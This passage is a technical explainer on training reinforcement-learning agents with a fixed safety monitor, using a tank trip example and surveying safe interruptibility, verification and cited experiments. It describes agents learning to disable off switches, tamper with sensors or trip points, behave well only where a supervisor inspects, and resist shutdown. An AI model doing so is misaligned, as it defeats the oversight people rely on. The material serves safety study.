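Whether a training run overflows also depends on its starting state. A run that began at 98, with the level rising by 5 points a minute, would overflow during the minute that the inlet takes to close. If a technician later moves the trip point or fits a slower valve, the agent's training no longer matches the equipment.

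### A monitor with memory

The filter in the theorem depends only on the current state and the proposed action. The tank's monitor also depends on the past, so the level alone does not fully describe the state. Suppose an agent observes only the level, and half of its visits to 80 percent happen during a shutdown. At that level, a request for 5 points raises the level by 3 half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half. The agent would treat the difference as random and expect an average rise of half a point, although the level never changes by that amount.

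Adding a timer to the agent's state solves this. Let n be the number of minutes until the inlet reopens. It starts at 11 with the reading that causes the trip, because the inlet takes a minute to close and then stays shut for ten.

| Timer n | Executed inflow | Timer one minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As requested | 11 if the new reading is 90 or above, otherwise 0 |
| 11 | As requested, while the inlet is closing | 10 |
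| 10 to 1 | Zero | n − 1 |

The level, the timer and the request together now determine what happens next, so the tank and monitor again form an ordinary decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this merged process, in which the timer is the monitor's memory here.

A sealed monitor may not expose its timer. If the agent can detect when the inlet valve closes, a few lines of software can count the time from that point. Otherwise, the agent could be given its last dozen or so level readings and infer from them whether a trip is in progress. Both methods require engineers to know that the timer exists. If the monitor has undocumented memory, such as a lockout after three trips in an hour, the agent would have the same problem as before.

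Some monitors track more than time. For example, an agent training near an aircraft with TCAS needs to know whether TCAS has already reversed its advisory, which it can do only once.

### Repeated triggering

An agent trained without the monitor may trip it repeatedly. Suppose engineers train an agent without the monitor to fill the tank to 99, and it requests 5 points a minute whenever the level is below 99. Once they add the monitor, the level climbs to the trip point, the inlet shuts, the level falls into the seventies, and the cycle repeats. The monitor trips three times every 50 minutes, or about 86 times a day, and the level averages 84. An agent trained to account for the monitor could hold the level at 89 without tripping it.

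Engineers call this repeated triggering "chattering." When a filter corrects each command separately, chattering can happen many times a second and make a machine jerk.

Chattering can persist even when the monitor is present in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a cause called action aliasing, in which a filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. If a limiter caps the inflow at 7 points, proposals of 8 and 20 have identical results. An agent that proposes 20 learns nothing from trying 19 or 18, so it has no reason to move towards 7. A trip gives the agent even less information, because every request during the shutdown produces zero inflow.

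The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the difference between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 8 is then penalized less than a proposal of 20, so the agent can learn which way to adjust its proposals. But the penalty also changes the agent's objective. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the only agent that found the best path was one that offered the shield three ranked choices and received no penalties.

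Markgraf and colleagues also compare treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, with building it into the policy and passing the learning signal back through it. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same for both. Aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this approach can match or beat the other. It also requires knowing how the filter's output responds to small changes in the proposed action, so a sealed monitor will usually have to remain part of the environment.

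Engineers must also decide whether the agent's training data should record the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because it produced the outcome. Li and colleagues record the proposed action with the reward that the executed one earned. Either choice can make sense. Recording the proposed action teaches the agent what happens when it makes that proposal. An agent trained only on executed actions learns how the equipment responds, but it may keep overrating actions that the monitor always blocks.

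### The drone experiments

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much difference training with a filter makes. The agent flew a Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, around a figure-eight. The limits on the drone's position were 5 percent tighter than the path, so it could not follow the whole path without breaking them. The filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and corrected any command it could not certify as safe.

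The team tried every combination of three changes to ordinary training. They trained each version five times in simulation and tested it, with the filter on, from the same 100 starting points.

- Filtering the agent's actions cut violations during training to nearly zero, especially together with safe starting points.
- Penalising corrections reduced violations and jerky commands and raised the return, though the effect depended on the size of the penalty.
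- Starting each run from a state that the filter could certify as safe made learning much faster and raised the return.

All three together gave the highest return and the fewest violations in training. A second set of simulations compared this combination with agents that had trained without the filter, some of which received a penalty for breaking the limits. The highest possible return was 250. A lower rate of change means smoother commands.

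| Training | Return with filter on | Rate of change of commands | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
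| All three changes, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only after training lowered the return of the agent that had no penalty from 222.1 to 200.2. Training with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 raised the filtered return by about 7 percent and more than halved the rate of change.

The advantage over the best penalised agent was only about 2 percent, which is small compared with the variation of about 14 points within each group. The best penalised agent also flew more smoothly than the agent with the highest return. Much of the improvement in flying therefore seems to come from learning where the limits are, whether from a filter or a penalty.

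A penalty would work less well for the tank. The drone's filter enforced the same limits that the agent was penalised for crossing, but the tank's monitor trips 10 points below the hazard. An agent penalised only for overflows would still aim for 99 and trip the monitor at 90. Engineers would have to penalise the trips themselves, so they would need to include the monitor, or a model of it, in training.

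The filter's clearest benefits came during training. The quickest agent with all three changes reached 80 percent of its final performance seven times faster than the quickest agent without them. To reach a return of 200, the agent without the changes needed 1.8 times as many steps. But each step with the filter took about five times as long to compute, because the filter had to solve a prediction problem. A monitor that compares one reading with one threshold would add almost no computing time.

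The team then tested the agents, all trained in simulation, on a real drone. Each agent made five flights of two laps around a figure-eight. The best agent trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 311.7 for one trained with a violation penalty of 1 and 263.5 for the one trained with neither. The penalised agent again flew more smoothly.

### Whether to train with the monitor or add it later

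Sometimes the monitor can't be added until deployment, for example when a company buys a finished agent from a supplier. As long as the monitor's assumptions hold, it prevents the hazard however the agent was trained. But an agent trained without the monitor may perform poorly and trigger it far more often than necessary.

When engineers control the training, recent work supports including the monitor in it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent then learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), which used a simulated drifting car, the filter corrected the agent heavily at first and less as training went on, and the agent learned faster than without the filter.

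*CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with a safety reward in training so that the robot can later run without the filter. A plant with a fixed monitor would keep the monitor on, but could train its agent the same way so that the monitor intervenes less often.

Such comparisons call for caution. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. Many comparisons had favoured the safe method, for instance by giving only its agents easier starting states, and almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the team corrected for this. In the drone study, too, only some of the agents had the help of safe starting points during training, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested all the agents from the same states and reported the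 effect of safe starts separately.

Hamilton and colleagues then trained 880 agents with several kinds of monitor. Agents learned best with monitors that switch to a backup controller at the edge of a precalculated safe set, rather than making the smallest possible correction. This is mildly encouraging for plants, because a trip is more like switching to a backup controller than making a small correction.

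Training with an installed monitor usually means training with a copy, since few plants would let an untrained agent cause trips on live equipment. The theorem assumes that the filter is the same in training and in service, and small differences can matter. If the simulated monitor trips at 90 but the real sensor reads 2 points high, an agent that has learned to hold the tank at 89 will trip the real monitor when it tries to do so. Engineers can vary the simulated trip point and sensor error from run to run, much as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the simulated drone's physics. The agent would then learn to stay a few points lower, which would reduce production somewhat.

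## Whether the agent ignores the monitor, relies on it or avoids it

An agent that has learned to hold the tank a few points below the trip level has changed its behaviour because of the monitor. Not every agent does so. Training can leave an agent with one of three attitudes to the monitor, a word that here describes only what the agent does:

- It may ignore the monitor and propose what it would propose if the monitor did not exist. In the tank, it keeps filling towards 99 and trips the monitor every time.
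- It may rely on the monitor, so that its good results depend on the monitor stepping in. It fills at full speed and has never learned to stop, because the monitor always stops the flow.
- It may avoid the monitor by changing its behaviour so that the monitor steps in less often. It could do this by holding the level at 85, or by raising the trip point if it has access to that setting.

While the monitor is on, an agent that ignores it can look the same as one that relies on it. Switching the monitor off in a simulator shows the difference, because the agent that ignores it levels off at 99 and the one that relies on it overflows the tank.

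### What the training log records

Whether the agent ignores the monitor, relies on it or avoids it depends largely on which action the training data record when the monitor overrides the agent. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 if it is executed, but nine times in ten the monitor replaces it with an action that gives 0. Action B always gives 5, and the monitor never replaces it. The agent proposes A 100 times, and the monitor replaces it exactly 90 times.

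| Action in the log | Entries for A | Total pay in those entries | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Proposed | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Both estimates are correct, because A is worth 10 when executed but the monitor is triggered by 90 of every 100 proposals of A, so proposing it earns only 1 on average. An agent that credits rewards to executed actions prefers A to B and keeps proposing it. An agent that credits rewards to its proposals chooses B, which earns 5 and never triggers the monitor. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that the log records proposals, because the monitor counts as part of the agent's environment.

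Crediting the agent's proposals discourages it from triggering interventions only to the extent that they reduce its reward. If the monitor replaced A four times in ten, proposing A would be worth 6, and both agents would propose it.

A fixed-logic monitor often blocks the same action every time. If it always blocks A, the log of executed actions has no entries for A, and the agent's estimate of A never changes from its starting value. An agent whose estimate starts above 5 will propose A forever. A neural network fills such gaps by extrapolating from similar actions. If inflows of 5, 6 and 7 filled the tank progressively faster, the network would probably rate an inflow of 8 higher still, even if a limiter never allows one.

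Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that on-policy methods, which learn only from data the current policy generated, must record the action the agent proposed. Off-policy methods can also learn from other data, so they can use either the proposed action or the one actually executed.

### Safe interruptibility

Some researchers have deliberately tried to build an agent that takes no account of interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Working outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5, so a robot that adapts to the shutdowns stays indoors, although its designers wanted it outside. A robot that could reach its own off button might learn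 to disable it.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. Let I(s) be 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and let θ be the probability that an interruption takes effect. The robot then follows

θ I(s) × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ I(s)) × (its own policy)

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted during training, it still learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, has this property. Sarsa, a standard on-policy method, needs a small change to gain it. Their definition also covers automatic monitors, such as one that detects a robot at the edge of a cliff. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the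 idea to several agents, whose joint policy can change when interruptions affect their learning.

The proof has an awkward requirement. The agent must go on trying every action, so some interruptions have to fail during learning. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ at step t is

θ = 1 − c / log t

where c is at most 1. With c at 1, about 7 percent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces the failures, but a real plant could not accept a monitor that deliberately let any dangerous action through. A copy of the monitor in a simulator could do so harmlessly.

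Making the agent ignore the monitor also fits a permanent monitor poorly. The designers of the warehouse robot did not consider the rain shutdowns part of its job. But a plant's monitor may stay in place for decades, so an agent that plans as if the monitor will never trip again is relying on a false assumption. Orseau and Armstrong see a similar difficulty with scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist these interruptions, but it should prepare its work for them, which they say may need a completely different solution. A trip at 90 percent resembles a scheduled interruption because the agent can predict it.

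### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put such cases into one framework. They add a selection function to the ordinary Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent follows policy π. Without a monitor, it equals the probability that π proposes a. In the example above, an agent that always proposes A has P_A(A) = 0.1.

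The function depends on the whole policy, whereas the filter φ(s, a) in the previous section depends only on the state and one proposed action. The function can therefore also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network, or tests the agent in a simulation, before letting it act. It also covers worn motors that no longer carry out commands reliably.

Langlois and Everitt then work out which policy each common learning objective leads to. The objectives agree when nothing alters the agent's actions, but they can disagree when something does. To see how, suppose a robot first chooses between two rooms. The monitored room offers actions A and B from the earlier example. The unmonitored room offers a single action that pays 3. (Discounting makes no difference here.)

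Direct reward maximisation scores a whole policy by the reward it actually collects. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and move towards those that score well. A policy that enters the monitored room and proposes B collects 5, the highest reward available, so this method adapts fully to the monitor.

Q-learning aims at Bellman optimality. It estimates Q(s, a), the return from executing a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

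Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The maximum includes actions the monitor would replace, and the equation does not include P_A. The agent therefore values the monitored room at 10, enters it, proposes A and earns 1 on average.

Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, so it uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum over all next actions. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa takes the next action from the agent's proposals, so P_A drops out and the agent behaves like Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proposed this version as a correction to Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed. It values the monitored room at only 1, because it would propose A there and the monitor would override A nine times in ten, so it goes to the unmonitored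 room. If placed in the monitored room, it would still propose A, because it evaluates its current action as though that action will be executed.

| Method | Room chosen | Proposal in the monitored room | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Monitored | B | 5 |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Monitored | A | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Unmonitored | A | 3 |

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small problems, in which the method keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. They also require that every action be executed in every state again and again, which is impossible if the monitor always blocks the same action. Empirical Sarsa has the further weakness that in some problems no policy satisfies its equations.

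### Two incentives and three experiments

Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent can gain by responding to interventions. An agent with an adversarial state incentive gains by moving to states where interventions constrain it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive gains by changing its immediate proposal, or the policy itself, so that no intervention follows. Direct reward maximisation creates both incentives, empirical Sarsa creates only the state incentive, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither.

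"Adversarial" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. An agent that holds the tank at 85 to prevent a trip is responding to the state incentive in a way its engineers will welcome. But tampering with the level sensor would also prevent the trip, and a reward based only on production and trips gives the agent no reason to prefer one method to the other. If the monitor is a learned model, the agent may also find inputs that fool it, as agents did in earlier work that Langlois and Everitt cite.

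In their first experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

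Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the payoffs and the 10 percent swap.

| Policy | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
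| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because these algorithms make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The agent cannot deceive the tank's monitor this way, because the monitor measures the level and does not evaluate the policy. Engineers who test an agent in a simulator before connecting it to the plant are more like the supervisor. If they feed the test results back into training, they reward the agent for passing the test, regardless of what it does afterwards.

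The other two experiments used small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later movements erratic. No method did the right thing in both grids. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa didn't account for changes to their actions, so they left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did account for them, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

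Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing which action to log. If the whisky grid recorded the agent's intended movements, a Q-learning agent would learn that whisky leads to trouble. At a plant, engineers could record the proposed action when the installed monitor intervenes and the executed action when a person presses the stop button. The agent would then learn to avoid tripping the monitor without learning to prevent people from stopping it. This works only if the intervention depends on what the agent proposes in the current state, so it would not help with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

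### Relying on the monitor

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether trained agents relied on the monitor by running them with it on and off. In one simulated task, a spacecraft had to dock gently with another, and the monitor enforced a speed limit that dropped as the two got closer. The figures below are for one on-policy method and one kind of monitor, with ten training runs in each group.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without |
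|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents that balanced a pendulum succeeded every time with or without the monitor. Even within a group that showed reliance, whether an agent relied on the monitor depended only on the random numbers that started its training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries some risk of reliance. Engineers therefore have to test the particular agent they plan to use.

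Recording executed actions did not solve the problem in two-dimensional docking, where agents that learned from the monitor's corrected actions also did worse once the monitor was off. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts that Q-learning from executed actions leads to the best policy for a world without a monitor. These agents used a different method, and the monitor had kept them from experiencing what happens when a spacecraft approaches too fast.

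The drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues shows that a penalty can strongly affect how much an agent relies on the filter. The agents in this table trained with the filter, safe starts and correction penalty described earlier.

| Weight of the penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

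The agents with the highest return were almost useless without the filter. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but varied widely without it. A weight of 100 lowered the filtered return by about 5 percent from its peak. All the agents still broke some limits when the filter was off, so a high return without the filter does not mean an agent is safe without it.

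Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that relying on the monitor is not a problem if it stays on whenever the agent is in use. Reliance can even help. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), simulated agents chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, in order to communicate less. Removing the monitor's overrides and the penalty for them cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart. The paper describes the monitor as a safety floor that the agent can use. It removed the overrides and the penalty together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

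The designers of a plant's monitor may have expected it to act less than once a year, but an agent that relies on it makes it act every time the agent leaves the stopping to the monitor. The monitor may also be out of service for a test or a repair. If the tank is then at 89 and the agent keeps requesting an inflow of 5 points a minute while the outlet drains 2, the level rises by 3 points a minute and the tank overflows in just under four minutes. Returning control to the old controller whenever the monitor is bypassed is a simple precaution, but it does not help if the monitor has a hidden fault.

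### Penalties and their side effects

The most direct way to make an agent avoid interventions is to penalize it when the monitor intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues point out that a penalty in the reward also teaches the agent about the later consequences of its actions, so it can move the agent well inside the safe region instead of just up to the boundary. With one on-policy method, penalties clearly improved performance in two balancing tasks, where staying safe and doing the task well largely coincide, but slightly reduced performance in a navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. With another method, heavier penalties sometimes made results on the pendulum task much worse.

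The size of the penalty decides how much production the agent will give up to prevent a trip. Suppose that noise in the level reading trips the monitor once a day if the agent holds the tank at 89, and almost never if it holds it at 85. The reward is the level at each minute, so the higher level earns an extra

4 × 1,440 = 5,760 points a day

A trip lowers the level by 20 points, and refilling takes four minutes at the fastest safe net rise of 5 points a minute. The agent loses about 140 points of reward. An agent that adapts perfectly to the monitor will therefore accept the daily trip, or 365 demands a year. Only a penalty above about 5,620 points per trip would make it choose 85. Adapting to the monitor does not by itself make demands rare, because the reward does not penalize wearing out the plant's protection.

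A penalty on the difference between proposed and executed actions can miss trips. If an agent causes a trip that shuts the tank's inlet and then proposes zero inflow for the next ten minutes, its proposals match the executed actions exactly and it receives no penalty. For this kind of monitor, the penalty should apply to the trip itself.

A penalty as large as 6,000 points also gives the agent a strong reason to prevent trips in any way it can, including by changing the trip point or influencing the sensor. Engineers need to prevent this before they raise the penalty. They also need to check for trips caused by faulty equipment, so that the agent is not penalised for something it did not do.

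### Which attitude suits a fixed monitor

Avoidance is best when the agent cannot reach the monitor's settings, sensors or wiring. The agent then has few ways to avoid trips other than staying within the limits, and the monitor remains a rarely used last defence. The agent should train with a faithful copy of the monitor, learn from its own proposals and receive a penalty for each trip. *FAITH* offers some support for training with a fixed monitor. In two simulated tasks, agents that learned with a finished filter did about as well as agents that learned while the filter was still developing.

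An agent that ignores interventions gains nothing by preventing them, which is an advantage if engineers cannot rule out tampering. Its weakness is the number of demands it causes, but a limiter can absorb most of them. The limiter described earlier keeps the level below 90 in normal operation, so an agent behind it could ask for full inflow indefinitely without causing a trip. This combination needs a limiter that can make small corrections smoothly, and it would work badly where every correction jerks a machine or interrupts a task.

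Relying on the monitor has little benefit in a plant. An agent that relies on the monitor places as many demands on it as an agent that ignores it, and may also be unable to control the process when the monitor fails.

### Larger models

The experiments above used small networks or tables of estimates. Language-model agents usually learn through policy search, which adjusts the whole policy towards behaviour that scored well. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's result for direct reward maximisation suggests that language-model agents would adapt to interventions and have both incentives, but this extrapolates from very small problems.

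*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals. This warning is based on expert judgement rather than an experimental result. It advises developers to build stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges, so that they work without the agent's cooperation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that some automated safety systems may also need the power to interrupt agents, because these systems can react faster than people. It also calls for a safe way to resume work after an unnecessary interruption.

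*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, tests whether an agent carries on after a stop signal. The agent is partway through a job such as moving warehouse stock, irrigating a field or dispensing medication, and a deadline or a nearly finished task gives it a reason to continue. A user, a reviewer or a monitor then tells it to stop. The agent fails if it carries out the next queued operation or resumes without clearance.

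In such a test the stop signal is a message, so the agent stops only if it complies. An installed monitor with its own valve can stop the flow whether or not the agent complies. The test is still relevant to the agent's other tools, which the monitor may not control. For example, if the agent kept running its queued commands after the monitor tripped, it could open the rinse line and keep filling the tank.

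## Verifying the agent and the monitor together

An agent and a monitor can each work as designed and still never complete a task together. Suppose the tank's agent has to bring the level to 95 and hold it there. Below 95, the agent requests 6 points a minute, for a net rise of 4. At 95 it requests 2, which matches the outlet, and above 95 it requests 1, so the level falls slowly.

| Minute | Level | Event |
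|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | The inlet is open and the level starts to rise |
| 4 | 92 | The monitor trips |
| 5 | 96 | The inlet closes |
| 15 | 76 | The inlet reopens |

After 15 minutes the tank is back where it started. Neither the agent nor the monitor keeps any record of earlier cycles, so the same 15-minute cycle repeats forever.

Testing the agent and the monitor separately would reveal no problem. Without the monitor, this agent would overshoot to 96 and settle at 95 after six minutes, and the monitor stops the level four points short of an overflow. The problem arises when they run together, because the agent's goal of 95 is above the monitor's trip point of 90. The resulting cycle also causes 96 trips a day, or about 35,000 demands a year.

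### Safety and progress

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, or progress, which means that something good eventually does. The tank's cycle is safe because the level stays below 100, but it makes no progress because the level never settles at 95. An agent that settled at 95 after letting the level reach 101 would make progress but be unsafe.

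Safety and progress need separate proofs because they fail in different ways. A recording that runs until the tank overflows proves a safety failure. Progress fails if the tank never settles, and no recording can prove that by itself, because the tank might settle after the recording ends.

To prove safety, engineers look for an invariant, which is a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes the hazard, and that the system cannot leave. To prove progress, they look for a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal and cannot fall forever, such as the number of minutes still needed. No such quantity exists for the trip cycle, because the tank keeps returning to the same state.

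A deadline makes progress testable. A requirement such as "the level settles at 95 within an hour" fails at a definite moment, like a safety property. Engineers have to choose the deadline carefully, because one that is too short would fail an agent and monitor that settle the level correctly but slowly.

Sprague and Ögren's behaviour trees, described earlier, have both kinds of proof, but only under strict conditions on each controller. Garg and colleagues list guaranteeing safety and liveness together as an open problem in learned control of robot groups.

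### Searching every combined state

Engineers who know the rules of both the agent and the monitor can combine the two into one system, called the product. Each state of the product pairs a state of the agent with a state of the monitor, and the product can take only the steps that both sets of rules allow.

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) gives the example of two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and hands them to the other, which takes them to the lander. The rovers' plans have two states each and the lander's has three, so the product of the three plans has 12. A program called a model checker searches the states that the product can reach. It confirmed the safety property that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and the progress property that whenever the first rover delivers samples, the lander eventually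 receives something. Gordon remarks that most readers would find it difficult or impossible to check these properties by looking at the diagrams of the three plans.

For a simple safety property, the model checker looks for a forbidden action the system can reach. For progress, it looks for a reachable loop that never includes the goal. A finite system that runs forever must eventually repeat a state, so if there is no such loop, the system always reaches its goal.

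The tank's product is small enough to search completely. The level, in whole points, has 101 values and the monitor's timer has 12, which makes 1,212 combinations. From any starting level below 90 with the inlet open, the tank ends up in one of four loops, depending on the remainder when the starting level is divided by 4. The loops peak at 94, 95, 96 and 97, so the tank doesn't overflow in any of them, but its level never settles.

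A tank that starts at 75 reaches 95 once in every cycle. If engineers had written the goal as "the level reaches 95", the model checker would have counted this cycle as a success. The goal has to state that the level stays at 95.

A search can also test repairs. Suppose engineers lower the agent's goal to 88 and leave the rest of its rule alone. A tank that starts at 76 then settles at 88 after three minutes. But a tank that starts at 75 rises to 91 and trips, trips again at 90, and settles only after 37 minutes. A goal of 86 avoids trips from every starting level below 90, because the agent asks for a net rise of 4 only when the level is below 86, so the level cannot reach 90. The level settles within 25 minutes.

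Verifying components together is difficult because the number of states multiplies with each new component. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. Some model checkers use a formula to describe large sets of states instead of listing each one. Gordon cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked by 1994, but adds that many of these techniques have restricted uses and few are fully automatic.

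Levels, speeds and distances also vary continuously, so no program can list all their values. Reachability analysis tracks ranges of values instead. If the tank's level is between 70 and 75 and the net rise over the next minute is between 0 and 5, the level after that minute is between 70 and 80. The agent and monitor together are safe if the calculated range never includes the hazard. Programs usually overestimate the range slightly so that it covers every case, so they sometimes report a danger that does not exist.

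Here too, the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives ten billion cells for only five variables. Könighofer and colleagues point out that many verification problems are undecidable for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switching, meaning no program can solve every case. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model or accept an overcautious answer.

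### Proving the tank safe from one fact about the agent

A trained agent may be a neural network with millions of parameters, which makes it impractical to construct the exact product of the agent and the monitor. With a contract, engineers only need to know that the agent satisfies it.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behind its limiter | The outlet drains 2 points a minute | The net rise is at most 5 points a minute |
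| Monitor and inlet valve | The net rise is at most 5, readings are correct, and the tank starts below 90 with the inlet open | The level stays below 100 |

The agent's guarantee supplies the monitor's main assumption, and the limiter makes it hold whatever the agent proposes. To prove the monitor's guarantee, let n be the timer from the earlier training example. It is 0 in normal operation, jumps to 11 at the reading that causes a trip, and then counts down. The invariant sets a limit on the level for each value of the timer:

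| Timer n | The level is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 11 | 95 |
| 10 to 1 | 80 + 2n |

The proof checks that every possible step keeps the level within these limits:

1. At n = 0 the level is below 90, so a minute later it is below 95. If the new reading is below 90, the timer stays at 0. Otherwise, the monitor trips and the timer becomes 11.
2. At n = 11 the level can rise by another 5 points while the inlet closes. It is then below 100, which is the limit for n = 10.
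3. From n = 10 down, the level and its limit both fall by 2 points a minute. The level is below 80 when the inlet reopens, which is within the limit for n = 0.

No limit in the table exceeds 100, so the tank never overflows. The proof applies to every agent that keeps the net rise within 5, including agents trained later. It also applies to the agent stuck in the endless trip cycle, so it does not show that an agent makes progress.

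Progress is harder to prove from contracts because the assumptions can be circular. The agent's contract can guarantee that the level settles at 86 if the inlet stays open. The monitor keeps the inlet open if the level stays below 90, which depends on the agent. Circular assumptions are harmless in a safety proof if each part only has to meet its guarantee for the next minute, given that the other has met its guarantee so far. In a progress proof, they can let both parts wait forever without breaking a guarantee, like two people who each promise to go through a door after the other.

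Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by proving one condition without assuming the other. With a goal of 86, the agent's own rule keeps the level below 90 if it starts below 90. The inlet therefore stays open, and the level reaches the goal.

### Supervisors that block each other

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, studies this kind of deadlock. It describes a process as a series of events, such as a valve opening or a reading crossing a threshold. A supervisor can forbid some events but not others. The supervisor is nonblocking if the process can reach its goal from every state the supervisor allows it to enter.

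Two supervisors can each be nonblocking and still block each other. Suppose a tank has a different monitor, which reopens the inlet only once the level is below 80, and an agent that also controls the outlet. To avoid wasting liquid, the agent closes the outlet whenever the inlet is shut. After a trip, the level stays at 96 because it can fall only through the outlet, which the agent keeps closed until the monitor reopens the inlet.

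The theory has an exact test for such conflicts. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of complete event sequences that the two supervisors allow, each ending at the goal. Let pre(K) be the set of all beginnings of the sequences in K. The supervisors do not conflict if

pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂)

The right side contains every beginning that both supervisors could complete, even if in different ways. The left side contains only those they could complete in the same way. The sequence of events that leads to the stuck tank is only on the right side.

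With a fixed monitor, engineers can treat the monitor as part of the process and its trips as events that the agent cannot forbid. An algorithm then works out the most freedom the agent can have. It starts with all states and repeatedly removes three kinds:

- unsafe states;
- states from which an event that the agent cannot forbid leads to a removed state;
- states from which the goal is out of reach.

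The algorithm stops when it has no more states to remove. If the goal is to hold the tank at 95, no states remain, because every reading of 90 or above causes a trip. Engineers would then know, before training anything, that no agent can do this job with this monitor in place. If the goal is 86, a workable set of states remains.

Nonblocking is a weaker requirement than progress. An agent that hovered at 80 forever would always be able to reach 86, so it would pass the nonblocking test without finishing the task.

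### Proving when a collision-avoidance advisory is safe

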